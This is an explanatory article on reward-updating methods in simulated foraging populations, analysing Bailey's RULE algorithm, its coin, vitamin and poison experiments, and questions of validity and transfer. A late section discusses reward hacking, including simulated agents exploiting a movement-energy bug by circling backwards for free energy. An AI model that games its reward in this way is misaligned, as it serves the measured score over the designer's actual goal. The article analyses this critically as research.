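# Testing reward-updating methods in simulated populations, and how far the results carry to other environments

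## Reward functions, reward updating and simulated populations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from a running numerical score. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. In most applications, a person writes this function and does not change it afterwards. Reward learning methods instead find a reward function from data or experience. Some of them keep changing the reward function while the learners are acting, which is called reward updating.

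Researchers can test reward updating in a simulated ecology, where a population of agents shares limited resources and lasts only if its members survive and reproduce. If the population revises its own rewards and so survives a threat that would otherwise have killed it, the method has had some effect, but it is harder to say how much. The modeller chose what the agents could be rewarded for, and part of the result may come from that choice. The threat also arose in only one artificial world, and the result may or may not hold in others.

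### One foraging animal

A simulated animal on a plain with berry bushes is an example of an agent, which is something that acts and learns. At each time step, the animal receives an observation, such as its hunger and whatever is in sight, and takes an action, such as turning, walking or biting. The observation usually covers only part of the true state of the world (it leaves out a bush behind a hill, for example). The animal's policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions. Learning changes the policy so that the animal collects more reward over time.

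"Over time" needs a precise meaning, because the animal often has to trade a small meal now against a larger one later. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the usual one. A policy $\pi$ is worth the sum of rewards it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

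Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the expectation averages over chance events. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a meal worth 1 that is one step away counts for 0.9, and a meal worth 2 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.7, so the animal does better to eat the small meal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 0.99 and about 1.8, so it does better to walk to the larger one.

The reward at each step is commonly a weighted sum. For the forager it might be

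$$R_t = \theta_{\text{food}}\, f_t + \theta_{\text{young}}\, b_t + \theta_{\text{pain}}\, p_t$$

where $f_t$ is the food eaten at that step, $b_t$ the number of offspring born and $p_t$ the injury suffered. Each term is a reward component, and each weight $\theta$ is a reward coefficient. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, gives his simulated animals a reward of this form. The form is common well outside ecology. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods in which language models write reward functions as code, describes most of those functions as weighted sums too.

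Changing the coefficients can change an animal's behaviour even if its environment stays the same. Suppose a bush behind thorns yields 3 units of food and one scratch, while a bush in the open yields half a unit and no scratch. With $\theta_{\text{food}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{pain}} = -2$, the thorny bush gives a reward of 1 and the open bush 0.5, so the animal learns to push through the thorns. If $\theta_{\text{pain}}$ is $-3$ instead, the thorny bush gives a reward of 0, so the animal learns to choose the open bush. Doubling every coefficient would change neither choice, since only their relative sizes matter.

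Choosing the components of a reward function is a separate decision from setting their coefficients. If the formula has no term for picking up pebbles, no adjustment of the existing coefficients will make pebbles rewarding in themselves. A modeller can include a pebble term with a coefficient at or near zero. This dormant component has almost no effect at the start, but later experience may raise its coefficient. The modeller still has to think of pebbles in advance. Bailey acknowledges this gap and writes that a complete approach would also include some way to discover and reward new actions.

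### The reward and the success measure

The experimenter judges a reward function by a separate success measure, also called the benchmark score or fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a robot arm that has to lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. The arm learns from a reward that adds up separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The success measure is the share of attempts that end in a two-second hold, so eight successes in ten attempts give 0.8.

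For the forager, the success measure might be whether the population is still alive after a hundred generations, which no single animal can observe. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on what rewards can express, allows for this by separating the designer, who holds the goal, from the agent, which does the learning. The designer may observe more than the agent does.

Bailey argues that rewarding an animal only for surviving offspring, which is the designer's goal, would make the signal too sparse. The animal has to eat and find a mate, perhaps many times over, before the first such reward arrives, and it is unlikely to complete the whole sequence by chance. Smaller, more frequent rewards for eating give it something to learn from on the way.

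There are two accounts of why the reward can differ from the success measure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the difference is a defect in the specification, because the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly and the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. An older line of work, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces to Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009, holds that the best reward for a given learner need not be the success measure, since a limited learner may do better by the designer's standard by pursuing something else. Both accounts can fit the same forager. A reward for eating helps an animal whose planning does not extend to its offspring, but it also keeps the animal eating after the berries turn toxic. A mismatch between reward and success measure is therefore weak evidence of a fault until someone looks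 at the behaviour it produces.

In an ecology, the success measure may also be unclear. Bailey doubts that anyone could find a unique one for an animal in a real ecosystem, where many tasks run at once and the challenges keep changing. He treats true success as unobservable and lets survival define it implicitly. This leaves the modeller less to specify, but the modeller still decides much of what survival requires by writing the rules for starvation, mating and ageing. An experimenter who calls a run successful because the population lasted to the end is also applying a success measure.

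### Three ways to obtain a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a record of an agent's behaviour. Nobody has to state a measure of success, but the method needs that record, which usually fits more than one reward function. If an animal spends every morning by the river, a reward for water, shade or fish could explain it. Bailey lists this ambiguity among the method's difficulties, along with its trouble learning from poor behaviour. He adds that it cannot supply rewards for situations nobody has yet seen, which matters most in a world where new things keep appearing.

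An experimenter can search for a reward function by choosing a success measure and looking for the reward that leads the learner to the highest expected score on it. Each round consists of proposing a reward, training a policy on it, scoring that policy by the success measure, and then keeping or revising the reward. Early work tried every candidate on a list. Later methods evolved small reward programs or adjusted coefficients by gradient, and recent ones have a language model rewrite the reward code. Most of the computation goes into training, since a fair trial of each candidate takes at least one training run. The result also depends on choosing the right success measure, because the search will favour whatever scores well on it.

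A population of agents can revise a reward function without anyone training a separate policy for each candidate reward and ranking the results. The agents start with some reward function and pass it to their offspring, and its coefficients shift over the generations as agents live and die. In Bailey's algorithm, RULE, a mother adjusts her coefficients based on her own life and passes the adjusted values to her offspring.

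This last approach is easy to confuse with evolutionary search, which also maintains a population. In the general scheme that Bai and colleagues describe, an outer loop generates candidate solutions and an inner loop runs each one on a reinforcement learning task to measure its fitness. The algorithm then selects the next generation using the experimenter's fitness function, whereas an animal in a simulated ecology reproduces if it finds food and a mate before it dies.

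Reward updating does not strictly need a population. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated designer to rewrite a language model's reward system during training, without reproduction. But something has to provide a reason to change the reward, and a lone forager is badly placed to do so. If it is rewarded for eating berries, it may receive a high reward for a day of eating toxic ones, with no sign of the harm in the rewards it learns from. It may eventually starve or die without offspring, but then no other animal is left to carry a corrected reward.

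A population supplies the missing comparison, because its members have different experiences and those differences affect who reproduces. Suppose half the foragers have a berry coefficient of 1.2 and half have 0.8, and a toxic berry spreads across the plain. Foragers with the higher coefficient leave one offspring each on average, and those with the lower leave 1.5. If offspring inherit the coefficient unchanged, the population's average falls from 1.0 to 0.96 in one generation and to about 0.92 in the next, though no animal has worked out that the berries are harmful. Where parents also adjust the coefficients before passing them on, parents with more offspring have more influence on the direction of change, an effect Bailey describes as a majority vote.

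Survival is a noisy measure of how good an animal's reward coefficients are. An animal with good coefficients can starve because it was born in a bad spot, and in a small population a few such accidents can shift the average coefficients. Similarly, Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a text on experiments in education, write that the survival of teaching customs over the centuries is "determined to a large extent by pure chance". One surviving population is therefore weak evidence for the method that produced it, and experimenters need repeated runs.

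### Four steps of transfer

Transfer is the extent to which a result from one environment holds in another. "Another environment" can mean very different things, so it helps to separate four steps that transfer may involve.

1. *New conditions in the same simulator.* The plain, the animals and the learning algorithm stay as they were, but the drought is longer or the berries are scarcer.
2. *Different simulated worlds or learners.* The plain becomes a forest with other food and other dangers, or the animals learn by a different algorithm. A coefficient that suits a slow learner may not suit a fast one.
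3. *Unfamiliar agents.* The animal meets others that did not grow up in its population. A policy of sharing food may work among relatives who share back and fail among strangers who don't.
4. *The physical or human world.* A robot has to forage with real wheels and a real battery, or people take the place of the simulated animals.

Success at one of these steps does not guarantee success at another. A foraging rule might transfer from the simulated plain to a robot in an empty arena but fail when a second, unfamiliar robot enters.

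At any of the four, the most useful evidence is a held-out test, meaning a test in worlds or among agents that played no part in training or in choosing the reward. Researchers can easily use the test to choose the reward without meaning to. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of validity to machine-learning benchmarks, requires the evaluation data to be independent of the tested model for results to generalise, and notes that reusing the same data over time violates this requirement. Someone who tries twenty sets of starting coefficients on the forest and reports the best one has used the forest to choose the reward, so the forest is no longer held out, even if the animals never trained there.

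### Internal and external validity

Campbell and Stanley separate the question of whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment (internal validity) from the question of which other populations and settings the effect extends to (external validity).

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, put both in terms of a treatment effect. They are concerned with large AI models, but the definition carries over to a simulated plain:

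$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the whole set-up (the world, the learner and the starting coefficients), $a$ for switching reward updating on, $\emptyset$ for leaving it off, and $y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the population survives and 0 if it dies out. Then $\tau$ is the difference that updating makes to the chance of survival in that set-up. Internal validity concerns whether a measured difference is really $\tau$, and external validity concerns whether $\tau$ stays the same when $\psi$ changes.

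Internal validity is in doubt if a population survives a drought with reward updating switched on but also evolves smaller bodies that need less food. Either the updating or the smaller bodies may have saved it. To find out, the experimenter has to run the same drought with evolution on and updating off, enough times to rule out luck.

Suppose that comparison shows that updating raises survival from two runs in ten to nine in ten, an estimated $\tau$ of 0.7. On this plain, the berries grow back within days. On an island where they take a season, the animals might starve before the coefficients have had time to shift, and $\tau$ could be close to zero. The estimate would still be correct for the plain, but it would lack external validity.

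Campbell and Stanley warn that internal and external validity are frequently at odds, since a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. Simulators are a clear example. An experimenter can repeat a history with a single switch changed, which no field biologist can do, and this makes internal validity easy to achieve. But that control depends on the simulated world being small and simple, which makes its resemblance to any other environment doubtful. König and colleagues argue that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that a result will hold at a larger scale, and that further experiments at that scale are needed. In the same way, simulating a thousand more droughts on the plain would reduce uncertainty about the plain but not about the island.

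Philosophers of science have reached a similar view of simulation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) classes simulations as agent-based when each individual follows its own local rules, as the foragers do. It holds that both laboratory experiments and simulations need a substantial argument to show that what they reveal about one system applies to another. It also describes the philosopher Wendy Parker's requirement that a simulation be unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false. In her view, too much evaluation only compares simulated output with observed data and notes the likeness. A simulated herd that shrinks in a drought and then recovers may look much like a real one, but many mechanisms would produce that curve, including some with no reward updating.

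## RULE: a population that revises its own rewards

Bailey tested reward updating by exposing simulated populations to the same growing supply of useless coins, with updating on and off. The agents earned reward for picking up coins and had learned to do so. A population that spent too much time on coins starved or stopped breeding. Every population died out without updating, but most survived with it because the reward for coins shrank almost to nothing over many generations.

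The comparison between runs is strong evidence that Bailey's algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), kept these populations alive, but weaker evidence about how it did so. RULE stopped working when the coin supply rose quickly and the agents' genes could mutate. The survival rates appear in the 2025 journal article. His 2024 preprint reported the coins experiment without repeat runs, and used a longer time limit and different settings in a later experiment.

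### The world and its agents

The agents, which Bailey calls Ents, are roughly spherical animals that live among plants on a small patch of ground. The simulation advances in steps of 0.02 seconds, and at first no Ent can live longer than 200 seconds. Staying alive uses energy, and so does every action. An Ent gets energy by biting plants or other Ents, or by processing inedible fruit into food. When its stores run out, it burns its own body mass, and it dies once it has lost a quarter of its peak lean mass.

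An Ent with enough mass and stored energy can become ready to give birth, and it gives birth when another Ent touches it. The Ent that gives birth is the mother and the other is the father, though any Ent can play either part. The newborn appears beside its mother with enough energy for about ten seconds, so it has to find food quickly. It inherits genes that set its maximum mass, lifespan and other properties of its body. In some runs the parents' genes mix and mutate, while in the others each newborn gets an exact copy of its mother's genes.

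At every step an Ent observes what lies along 17 lines of sight and 22 other quantities, such as its hunger, the coins it holds and the number of Ents nearby. It can then take actions such as turning, pushing forwards or backwards, biting, and picking up or dropping something. All the Ents share a single policy, a neural network trained on every Ent's experience at once with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. A newborn therefore acts on everything the population has learned so far, and two Ents with the same observations have the same chance of taking each action.

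The reward has seven components:

$$R = \theta_{\text{eat}}\, f + \theta_{\text{birth}}\, b + \theta_{\text{pain}}\, p + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \theta_j\, \Delta C_j$$

The first three terms are the same as in the forager's reward. Both parents receive the reward for a birth, and the pain term covers collisions, bites and death before the maximum lifespan. The last four terms reward changes in an Ent's holdings of four "currencies", things Ents can give to one another. Coins are the fourth currency, so their coefficient is $\theta_4$.

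The coefficients start at 1 for births, 0.3 for eating, 0.3 for coins and 0.1 for each of the other currencies. The coefficient for pain stays at $-1$, and the other six can rise or fall relative to it.

### How a mother changes the coefficients

Each Ent inherits its coefficients and a table of expectations from its mother. For every component except pain, the table gives the total reward an Ent should have collected by a given age, in 20-second bands.

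1. While an Ent lives, RULE keeps a running total $A_i$ of the reward it has received from each component $i$.
2. When the Ent gives birth, RULE looks up the expectation $E_i(\tau)$ for the mother's age band $\tau$ and compares it with $A_i$.
3. If the mother has received more than expected, RULE raises the coefficient by a fixed amount $\beta_i$ and the expectation by a fixed amount $\alpha_i$. If she has received less, it lowers them by the same amounts.
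4. The newborn receives copies of the new values.

In symbols, the update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \beta_i\, \text{sign}\big(A_i - E_i(\tau)\big), \qquad E_i(\tau) \leftarrow E_i(\tau) + \alpha_i\, \text{sign}\big(A_i - E_i(\tau)\big)$$

Suppose a mother has a coin coefficient of 0.30 and has inherited an expectation for her age of 1.50, the equivalent of five coins. She has picked up six, so her total is 1.80. Bailey's step for the coin coefficient is 0.0114, so her offspring inherits a coefficient of 0.3114. If the step for the expectation is 0.06, the offspring also inherits an expectation of 1.56. A mother who had picked up four coins would have passed on a coefficient of 0.2886 and an expectation of 1.44.

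The size of the surplus doesn't affect what a mother passes on, so a mother with sixty coins would pass on the same 0.3114 as a mother with six. In the published algorithm, the new values also replace the mother's own, so if she gives birth again, her later offspring can inherit several steps of change.

RULE raises the coefficient for anything the mother got more of than expected, even if it harmed her. The reward for harmful coins falls only if the Ents that collect many of them have fewer offspring. Suppose half the Ents collect more coins than expected and average 0.8 offspring, while the other half collect fewer and average 1.2. Then 40% of newborns inherit an increase of 0.0114 and 60% inherit a decrease of the same size, so the average coefficient falls by about 0.0023 in a generation.

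This also makes RULE slow. Even if every birth in a line of descent lowered the coin coefficient, it would take 24 births to fall from 0.30 to about 0.03, and the population has to stay alive in the meantime.

### Why the step size needs a limit

The running total $A_i$ includes the coefficient. For example, six coins add 1.80 to the total when the coefficient is 0.30. Changing the coefficient therefore changes the totals that determine the next change.

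If the offspring that inherits a coefficient of 0.3114 and an expected total of 1.56 collects the usual five coins, its total is 1.557. This is just under the expected total, so it passes on a decrease and the coefficient returns to 0.30. If the coefficient step were 0.015 instead of 0.0114, the offspring would inherit 0.315 and earn 1.575 from five coins. This is more than 1.56, so it would pass on another increase. Its offspring would inherit 0.33 and 1.62, earn 1.65 from five coins, and pass on a further increase. The coefficient would rise to its maximum although nobody after the first mother had collected an unusual number of coins. If the first mother had collected four coins, the coefficient would have fallen in the same way.

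The limit follows from comparing the two steps. Let $T_i$ be the total expected reward from a component and $n_i = T_i/\theta_i$ the number of coins (or meals, or births) behind it. Raising the coefficient by $\beta_i$ adds $\beta_i n_i$ to the reward of an Ent that behaves as usual. The expectation rises by $\alpha_i$, which Bailey sets to $T_i/n_u$, with $n_u = 25$. The expectation keeps ahead of the reward only if $\beta_i n_i < \alpha_i$, which gives

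$$\beta_i < \frac{T_i}{n_i\, n_u} = \frac{\theta_i}{n_u}$$

For coins the limit is 0.3/25, or 0.012. (The example uses a single age band. With several bands, $T_i$ and $n_i$ are sums over all of them. The same limit then holds on average, because a new coefficient changes the reward at every age while each birth adjusts the expectation at only one.)

According to the appendix, the coefficients always ran to their minimum or maximum once $\beta_i$ reached $T_i/n^2$. The appendix defines both $n_i$ and $n_u$ but not $n$. Here $n^2$ must stand for the product $n_i n_u$, because the listed $\beta_i$ is exactly 0.95 times $\theta_i/25$ for five of the six adjustable components. Squaring either number alone would make the limit for coins more than two hundred times too large or too small. The match for eating requires the appendix's starting coefficient of 0.25 instead of the 0.3 in the main text.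 The exception is births, whose step is only 0.005, far below its limit of 0.04.

A factor of 0.95 is only just inside the stable range, and Bailey calculated the increments for a world with few coins. In the example above, once the usual number of coins rises from five to six, a coefficient step of 0.0114 adds 0.068 to an Ent's reward, more than the 0.06 added to the expectation. A growing coin supply can therefore push RULE into the unstable range, where a small lead in either direction keeps growing. This may help explain why the coin coefficient finished either close to zero or at its maximum of 1 in every surviving population.

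The limit does not cover a second feedback loop, in which a higher coin coefficient trains the shared policy to collect more coins, and collecting more coins raises the coefficient again. Only the lower birth rate of heavy collectors counteracts this loop.

### How an inherited coefficient affects behaviour

Ents share one policy, and the appendix's full list of what an Ent observes does not include its reward coefficients. An Ent born with a coin coefficient of 0.1 therefore acts just like one born with 0.5 in the same situation. The coefficient affects only the reward used in training, where the shared policy learns from a mixture of all the Ents' coefficients. If each forager learned its own policy instead, one that inherited a low reward for toxic berries would eat fewer of them and might leave more offspring.

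An Ent with a low coin coefficient therefore has no advantage over its neighbours. The coefficient cannot be why some Ents collect fewer coins, so the difference must come from something else, such as where they happen to live. RULE records that difference in the coefficients of their offspring. If those Ents also have more offspring, the average coefficient falls, and the whole population's policy shifts away from coins.

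Bailey describes lineages in which heavy collectors give birth to other heavy collectors. When genes are fixed and the policy cannot take the coefficients into account, the most likely explanation is location. Coins fall in one part of the world and newborns appear next to their mothers, so the offspring of an Ent that lives among coins will also start life among coins.

RULE is a less direct test of inherited rewards than it first appears. The rewards evolve in the sense that they pass from mother to offspring and change with reproductive success. But selection acts on the mothers' experiences, and a coefficient does not affect the survival of the Ent that carries it.

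### The coins challenge

Before the experiments, Bailey trained the shared policy with fixed rewards while 10 coins fell every ten seconds. Whenever a population died out, he reset the world and continued training, until the Ents could sustain a population and were collecting coins. He then ran this policy for another 10,000 seconds with learning off to find the starting expectations. After that he did not reset the world, and a run ended if its population died out.

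Experiment 1 tested whether too high a supply of coins could make a population collapse. Ten populations ran for 10,000 seconds at each of ten constant rates between 0 and 80 coins per ten seconds, using the trained policy with no further learning. Rates up to 30 had no effect on survival, but every population collapsed at rates of 50 and above.

In Experiment 2 the supply started at 10 coins per ten seconds and grew steadily, reaching 107 in the slow version and 150 in the fast one after 10,000 seconds. When the runs stopped at 20,000 seconds, or a hundred full lifespans, the rates were 204 and 290. Bailey decided in advance that RULE would succeed if populations survived increases that were fatal under the same conditions without it.

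The table gives the number of populations that survived. The percentages in brackets are exact 95% binomial intervals, calculated from those counts.

| Processes switched on | Fast increase | Slow increase |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed policy) | 0 of 10 (0–31%) | 0 of 10 (0–31%) |
| Gene evolution | 0 of 10 (0–31%) | 0 of 10 (0–31%) |
| Learning | 0 of 10 (0–31%) | 0 of 10 (0–31%) |
| Learning and gene evolution | 0 of 10 (0–31%) | 0 of 10 (0–31%) |
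| Learning and RULE | 10 of 12 (52–98%) | 8 of 10 (44–97%) |
| Learning, RULE and gene evolution | 0 of 12 (0–26%) | 9 of 12 (43–95%) |

At the fast rate, learning alone increased the average time a population lasted from 5,020 seconds with a fixed policy to 7,925 seconds. But the populations that kept learning used the extra time to collect more coins, and none lasted beyond 10,200 seconds.

With RULE and no gene evolution, coin collection first rose with the supply and then fell, while most populations stayed roughly the same size. In the survivors, the coin coefficient ended at an average of 0.04 under the fast increase and 0.03 under the slow one. The coefficients for eating and births ended at 0.32 and 0.97, close to their starting values. The Ents still picked up nearby coins, but they no longer left food or a potential mate to get them. Four of the 22 populations still died out. Bailey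 notes that some collapsed after the coin coefficient was already near zero, and attributes this to the role of chance in small populations.

When genes could evolve, the outcome depended on the speed of the increase. Under the slow increase, the Ents' average maximum mass fell from 25 kg to 13.6 kg and maximum lifespan from 200 seconds to 118, and they began to breed at a much smaller size. These populations grew larger than any others in the study. Under the fast increase, all twelve populations died out. Bailey's explanation is that mutation had made gene values more varied, and under heavy pressure from coins the harmful combinations reduced the population before RULE could take effect. As a population shrinks, there are more coins per remaining Ent, which speeds up the collapse.

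### Vitamins and poisons

Experiment 3 gave the coins direct effects on the body, with RULE on and gene evolution off. A strong vitamin added 10 units of energy, ten times what a newborn starts with, and multiplied the chance of becoming ready to give birth by 5. A weak vitamin added 0.5 units and multiplied the chance by 1.25. A strong poison removed 2 units and cut the chance to a tenth, and a weak poison removed 0.5 units and halved it.

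| Coins act as | Supply increase | Survived | Final coin coefficient | Final eating coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong vitamin | Fast | 6 of 6 (54–100%) | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Weak vitamin | Fast | 6 of 6 (54–100%) | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Weak poison | Slow | 9 of 12 (43–95%) | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Strong poison | Fast | 0 of 12 (0–26%) | – | – |

The coin coefficient moved in the right direction each time a population survived. This is the best evidence that RULE responds to what an object does, since it raised the reward for vitamins and lowered it for poison from the same starting coefficient of 0.3.

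The final values don't measure how good or bad the object was. The strong vitamin supplied twenty times as much energy as the weak one, yet the coin coefficient ended at its maximum of 1 with both. It took about 4,000 seconds to get there with the strong vitamin and 8,000 with the weak one. The eating coefficient fell further with the weak vitamin, which gave the Ents less to live on. With poison, the coin coefficient could have fallen as low as $-1$, which would have made picking up the poison unpleasant in itself, but it stopped just above zero. Bailey also argues more generally that nobody could read a population's underlying goals from its updated rewards, because the same reward can serve several ends.

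The survival figures for vitamins add little evidence that RULE helps, because the results include no vitamin runs without it. A population that gets extra energy and births from every coin might have done well with its old rewards. The evidence from the weak poison is stronger, even without a matching control, because every population without RULE died out with ordinary coins, and poisonous coins should be worse.

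The strong poison result is harder to interpret. Bailey attributes the collapse to speed, arguing that the poison's harm outpaced the change in behaviour. But according to his results table, the populations that died faced a stronger poison as well as a faster increase, so either difference could have killed them. However, an appendix figure caption describes runs with the weaker poison at the faster rate, a combination missing from the table. If the caption is right and the table is wrong, only the speed changed and his explanation stands. Running both poisons at both speeds would show whether strength or speed caused the collapse.

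### Did reward updating save the populations?

Some populations had learning alone, and others had both learning and RULE. All had the same world, starting policy and coin supply, and their genes could not change. Adding RULE to learning raised the chance of survival by an estimated 0.83 under the fast increase and 0.80 under the slow one (the treatment effect, $\tau$).

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Ten of the 22 populations in the fast comparison survived, and all ten had RULE. If RULE had made no difference, the probability of that split would be about 1 in 10,000, and the probability of the split in the slow comparison would be about 1 in 2,800. The intervals are wide, though, so the true effect could be much smaller than 0.8. All the runs also seem to start from one trained policy, so the intervals reflect random variation between runs but not in training.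 Another round of training might have produced Ents that behave differently.

Even within the same simulator, a change in conditions can remove the whole benefit of RULE. With gene evolution on, the estimate of $\tau$ is 0.75 under the slow increase and zero under the fast one, where populations died out with or without RULE.

Bailey points out that the Ents could have earned more under the original reward function by collecting fewer coins, since they would have eaten more, bred more and avoided the penalty of $-1$ for an early death. By his account, the populations died before they learned this policy, so the difference RULE made does not show that fixed rewards were bound to fail.

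The discount factor may be part of the reason. Bailey used $\gamma = 0.99$, and the Ents choose an action every 0.02 seconds. If the discount applies at each choice, an event ten seconds away is 500 steps away, and $0.99^{500}$ is about 0.007. The penalty for starving in ten seconds then counts for 0.007, while a coin within reach counts for 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the same penalty would count for 0.95. A learner with a higher discount factor might have survived with the original rewards, though a longer horizon can also make learning slower and less stable. Experiment 2 did not include such a learner, so although RULE rescued the learner it tested, changing the rewards may not have been the only way to do so.

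The experiments also lack a control in which mothers pass on random changes to the reward coefficients, equal in size to RULE's updates. RULE makes the coefficients vary between Ents, and it also steers them by comparing each mother's reward with an expectation. None of the six conditions separates these two effects. The runs with gene evolution do not separate them either, because mutation does not change the reward coefficients.

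Random steps would probably fail because an Ent's coefficient does not affect its own behaviour, so without the comparison nothing would connect low coin coefficients with more births. But Bailey suggests that disturbing the rewards may also help the network keep learning over a long run, and random steps might do that just as well. The final coefficients suggest that this was not the main effect, since the survivors had cut the reward for coins by around 90% and left those for eating and births almost unchanged.

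### Was the falling coin reward a response to the threat?

Bailey's plots show the coin coefficient falling from the start of the run, when coins were still scarce. In Experiment 1, supplies of up to 30 coins per ten seconds did not affect survival. The growing supply passed that level only after about 1,430 seconds in the fast version and 2,060 seconds in the slow one. By that standard, the decline began before coins could have threatened the population.

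Bailey also ran controls in which the supply stayed at 10, but he does not report how the coin coefficient changed in them, which is the obvious check. He does report that every population survived, so RULE does no obvious damage in a safe world. The appendix has plots of the repeat runs, but their captions cover only runs with a rising supply. For the controls that combined RULE with gene evolution, Bailey says that no coefficient increased systematically, which does not rule out a decrease.

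If the coefficient also falls under a constant supply, RULE still saved the populations, but it would have done so because it was already lowering a reward that Bailey had deliberately set too high. The reduction happened to arrive in time. That is less impressive than responding to a new danger, and it would make the outcome depend heavily on the timing of the threat.

A downward drift for all objects is unlikely, because the same coefficient rose to 1 with vitamins, including in a further experiment where it started near zero. A drift that affects only useless objects is still possible. It might even be a sensible response, because collecting ten coins takes some time and energy that an Ent could have spent on food. The constant-supply data would show how much of the fall came from this small, permanent loss and how much from the growing supply.

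### Reward hacking

An agent that can influence its own reward function might raise its rewards without doing anything more useful. Bailey calls this reward hacking and considers whether RULE allows it. In principle, the Ents could behave in ways that raise their coefficients, and then earn more for the same actions.

He looked for reward inflation in the constant-supply runs with RULE and gene evolution. Nothing in that world threatened the population, and every adjustable coefficient except the one for births started well below its maximum of 1, leaving plenty of room to rise. He found no systematic increase. He suggests that the need to survive limits the rewards, because a population drawn further into one activity has less time for the others it needs.

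The training method also gives the Ents little incentive to inflate their rewards on purpose. Proximal policy optimisation normally credits an action with the reward that the same agent later receives, but a higher coefficient mostly benefits the agent's offspring. The feedback loops in RULE are a more likely source of inflation, since they can raise a coefficient without any agent gaining from the increase in advance. The absence of inflation in a stable world, where the step size is within its limit, is only modest evidence that rewards would not inflate in a changing one.

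In the coins challenge the evidence is more mixed. Populations with RULE reduced the coin reward to a level they could survive and went on collecting a few coins, whereas they abandoned the weak poison almost completely. When gene evolution was on and the supply of coins rose slowly, they eventually collected nearly every coin that fell. They could do this without collapsing because the smaller, shorter-lived Ents were so numerous. Bailey describes this as co-operation between evolution, learning and reward updating, since the population survived and also obtained the coin reward. He leaves open whether a more complex world would offer more harmful opportunities.

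The Ents did find one real exploit, early in the project and unrelated to RULE. A programming mistake had reversed the sign of velocity in the calculation of energy used for movement, so moving backwards supplied energy. The Ents soon learned to travel backwards in tight circles as fast as they could, without eating. Bailey mentions this as an amusing error, but it also reveals a weakness in the idea that survival keeps hacking in check. The need to survive can discourage only exploits that deprive the population of food, time or offspring. This one did not, because an Ent that gets free energy from moving in circles is in no danger of starving.

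## Which parts of RULE's result the modeller chose

Bailey describes the components of his reward function as "somewhat arbitrary". His defence is that they produce populations that last, but he concedes that they limit how far the results generalise, because RULE can adjust only the components already in the formula.

RULE determined which way six coefficients moved. The modeller chose almost everything else about them before the first run, and different conclusions depend on different choices.

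| Choice | Setting | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Seven, including one for coins | Whether the reward for coins can change at all |
| Starting coefficients | 1 for births and 0.3 for eating | Whether there is a lasting population to test |
| Coin coefficient | 0.3 at the start | Whether coins are dangerous |
| Pain coefficient | Fixed at −1 | Whether coefficients from different runs are comparable |
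| Limits | −1 to 1 for currencies, 0 to 1 for eating and births | How high the reward for vitamins can go |
| Step sizes | 0.0114 for coins | Which threats arrive too fast for RULE |

Bailey chose the starting coefficients by trial and error, looking for rewards and genes that would let training produce a lasting population. This amounts to searching for a reward function by hand, with survival as the measure of success. RULE then started from a reward function that was good enough except for one coefficient. These experiments don't test whether it could build a workable reward function from a bad one.

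The coins were dangerous because their coefficient was high, so the coins challenge tests whether RULE can undo a mistake that the modeller made on purpose. This is reasonable to test, since people who write reward functions do make such mistakes. But this threat is unusually easy for RULE to remove, because lowering one coefficient eliminates it completely, while a drought would remain after any change to the rewards.

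The step sizes depend on $n_u$, the number of generations an adjustment should take, which Bailey set to 25. With $n_u = 10$, the stability limit for the coin step would be 0.03 instead of 0.012. A step just below that limit would take the coin coefficient from 0.30 to 0.03 in 10 births instead of 24. Some of the populations that died under the fastest threats might then have changed in time, so their deaths are evidence only about RULE with $n_u = 25$. Larger steps would also make the coefficients noisier. Bailey notes that $n_u$ could become a gene and evolve.

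### Why a coefficient does not measure value

There are several reasons not to read a final coin coefficient of 0.04 as the population's estimate of what a coin is worth.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, just as it left the forager's choice of bush unchanged. A coin coefficient of 0.3 can therefore be interpreted only once something else fixes the scale. In RULE, the pain coefficient fixes it by staying at −1, so a coin reward of 0.3 always offsets 0.3 of a unit of pain.

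This anchor may have a gap. Bailey set the reward for being bitten to the eating coefficient times the pain coefficient, which is −0.3 at the start. If the simulation recalculates that product as the eating coefficient changes, the penalty for a bite shrinks whenever the reward for eating does. In the weak-vitamin runs, where the eating coefficient ended at 0.04, the penalty would have been almost zero.

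The scale can also affect behaviour in practice. Many learners, including the Ents, receive a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps them exploring. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which changes to the rewards leave such a learner's behaviour unchanged, and multiplying all the rewards by a constant is not one of them. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 more than another and the bonus has a weight of 1. The learner then picks the better action 62% of the time, and doubling all the rewards raises this to 73%. A general rise in the coefficients could therefore make the Ents act less randomly without changing what they prefer, unless the software rescales rewards before each update.

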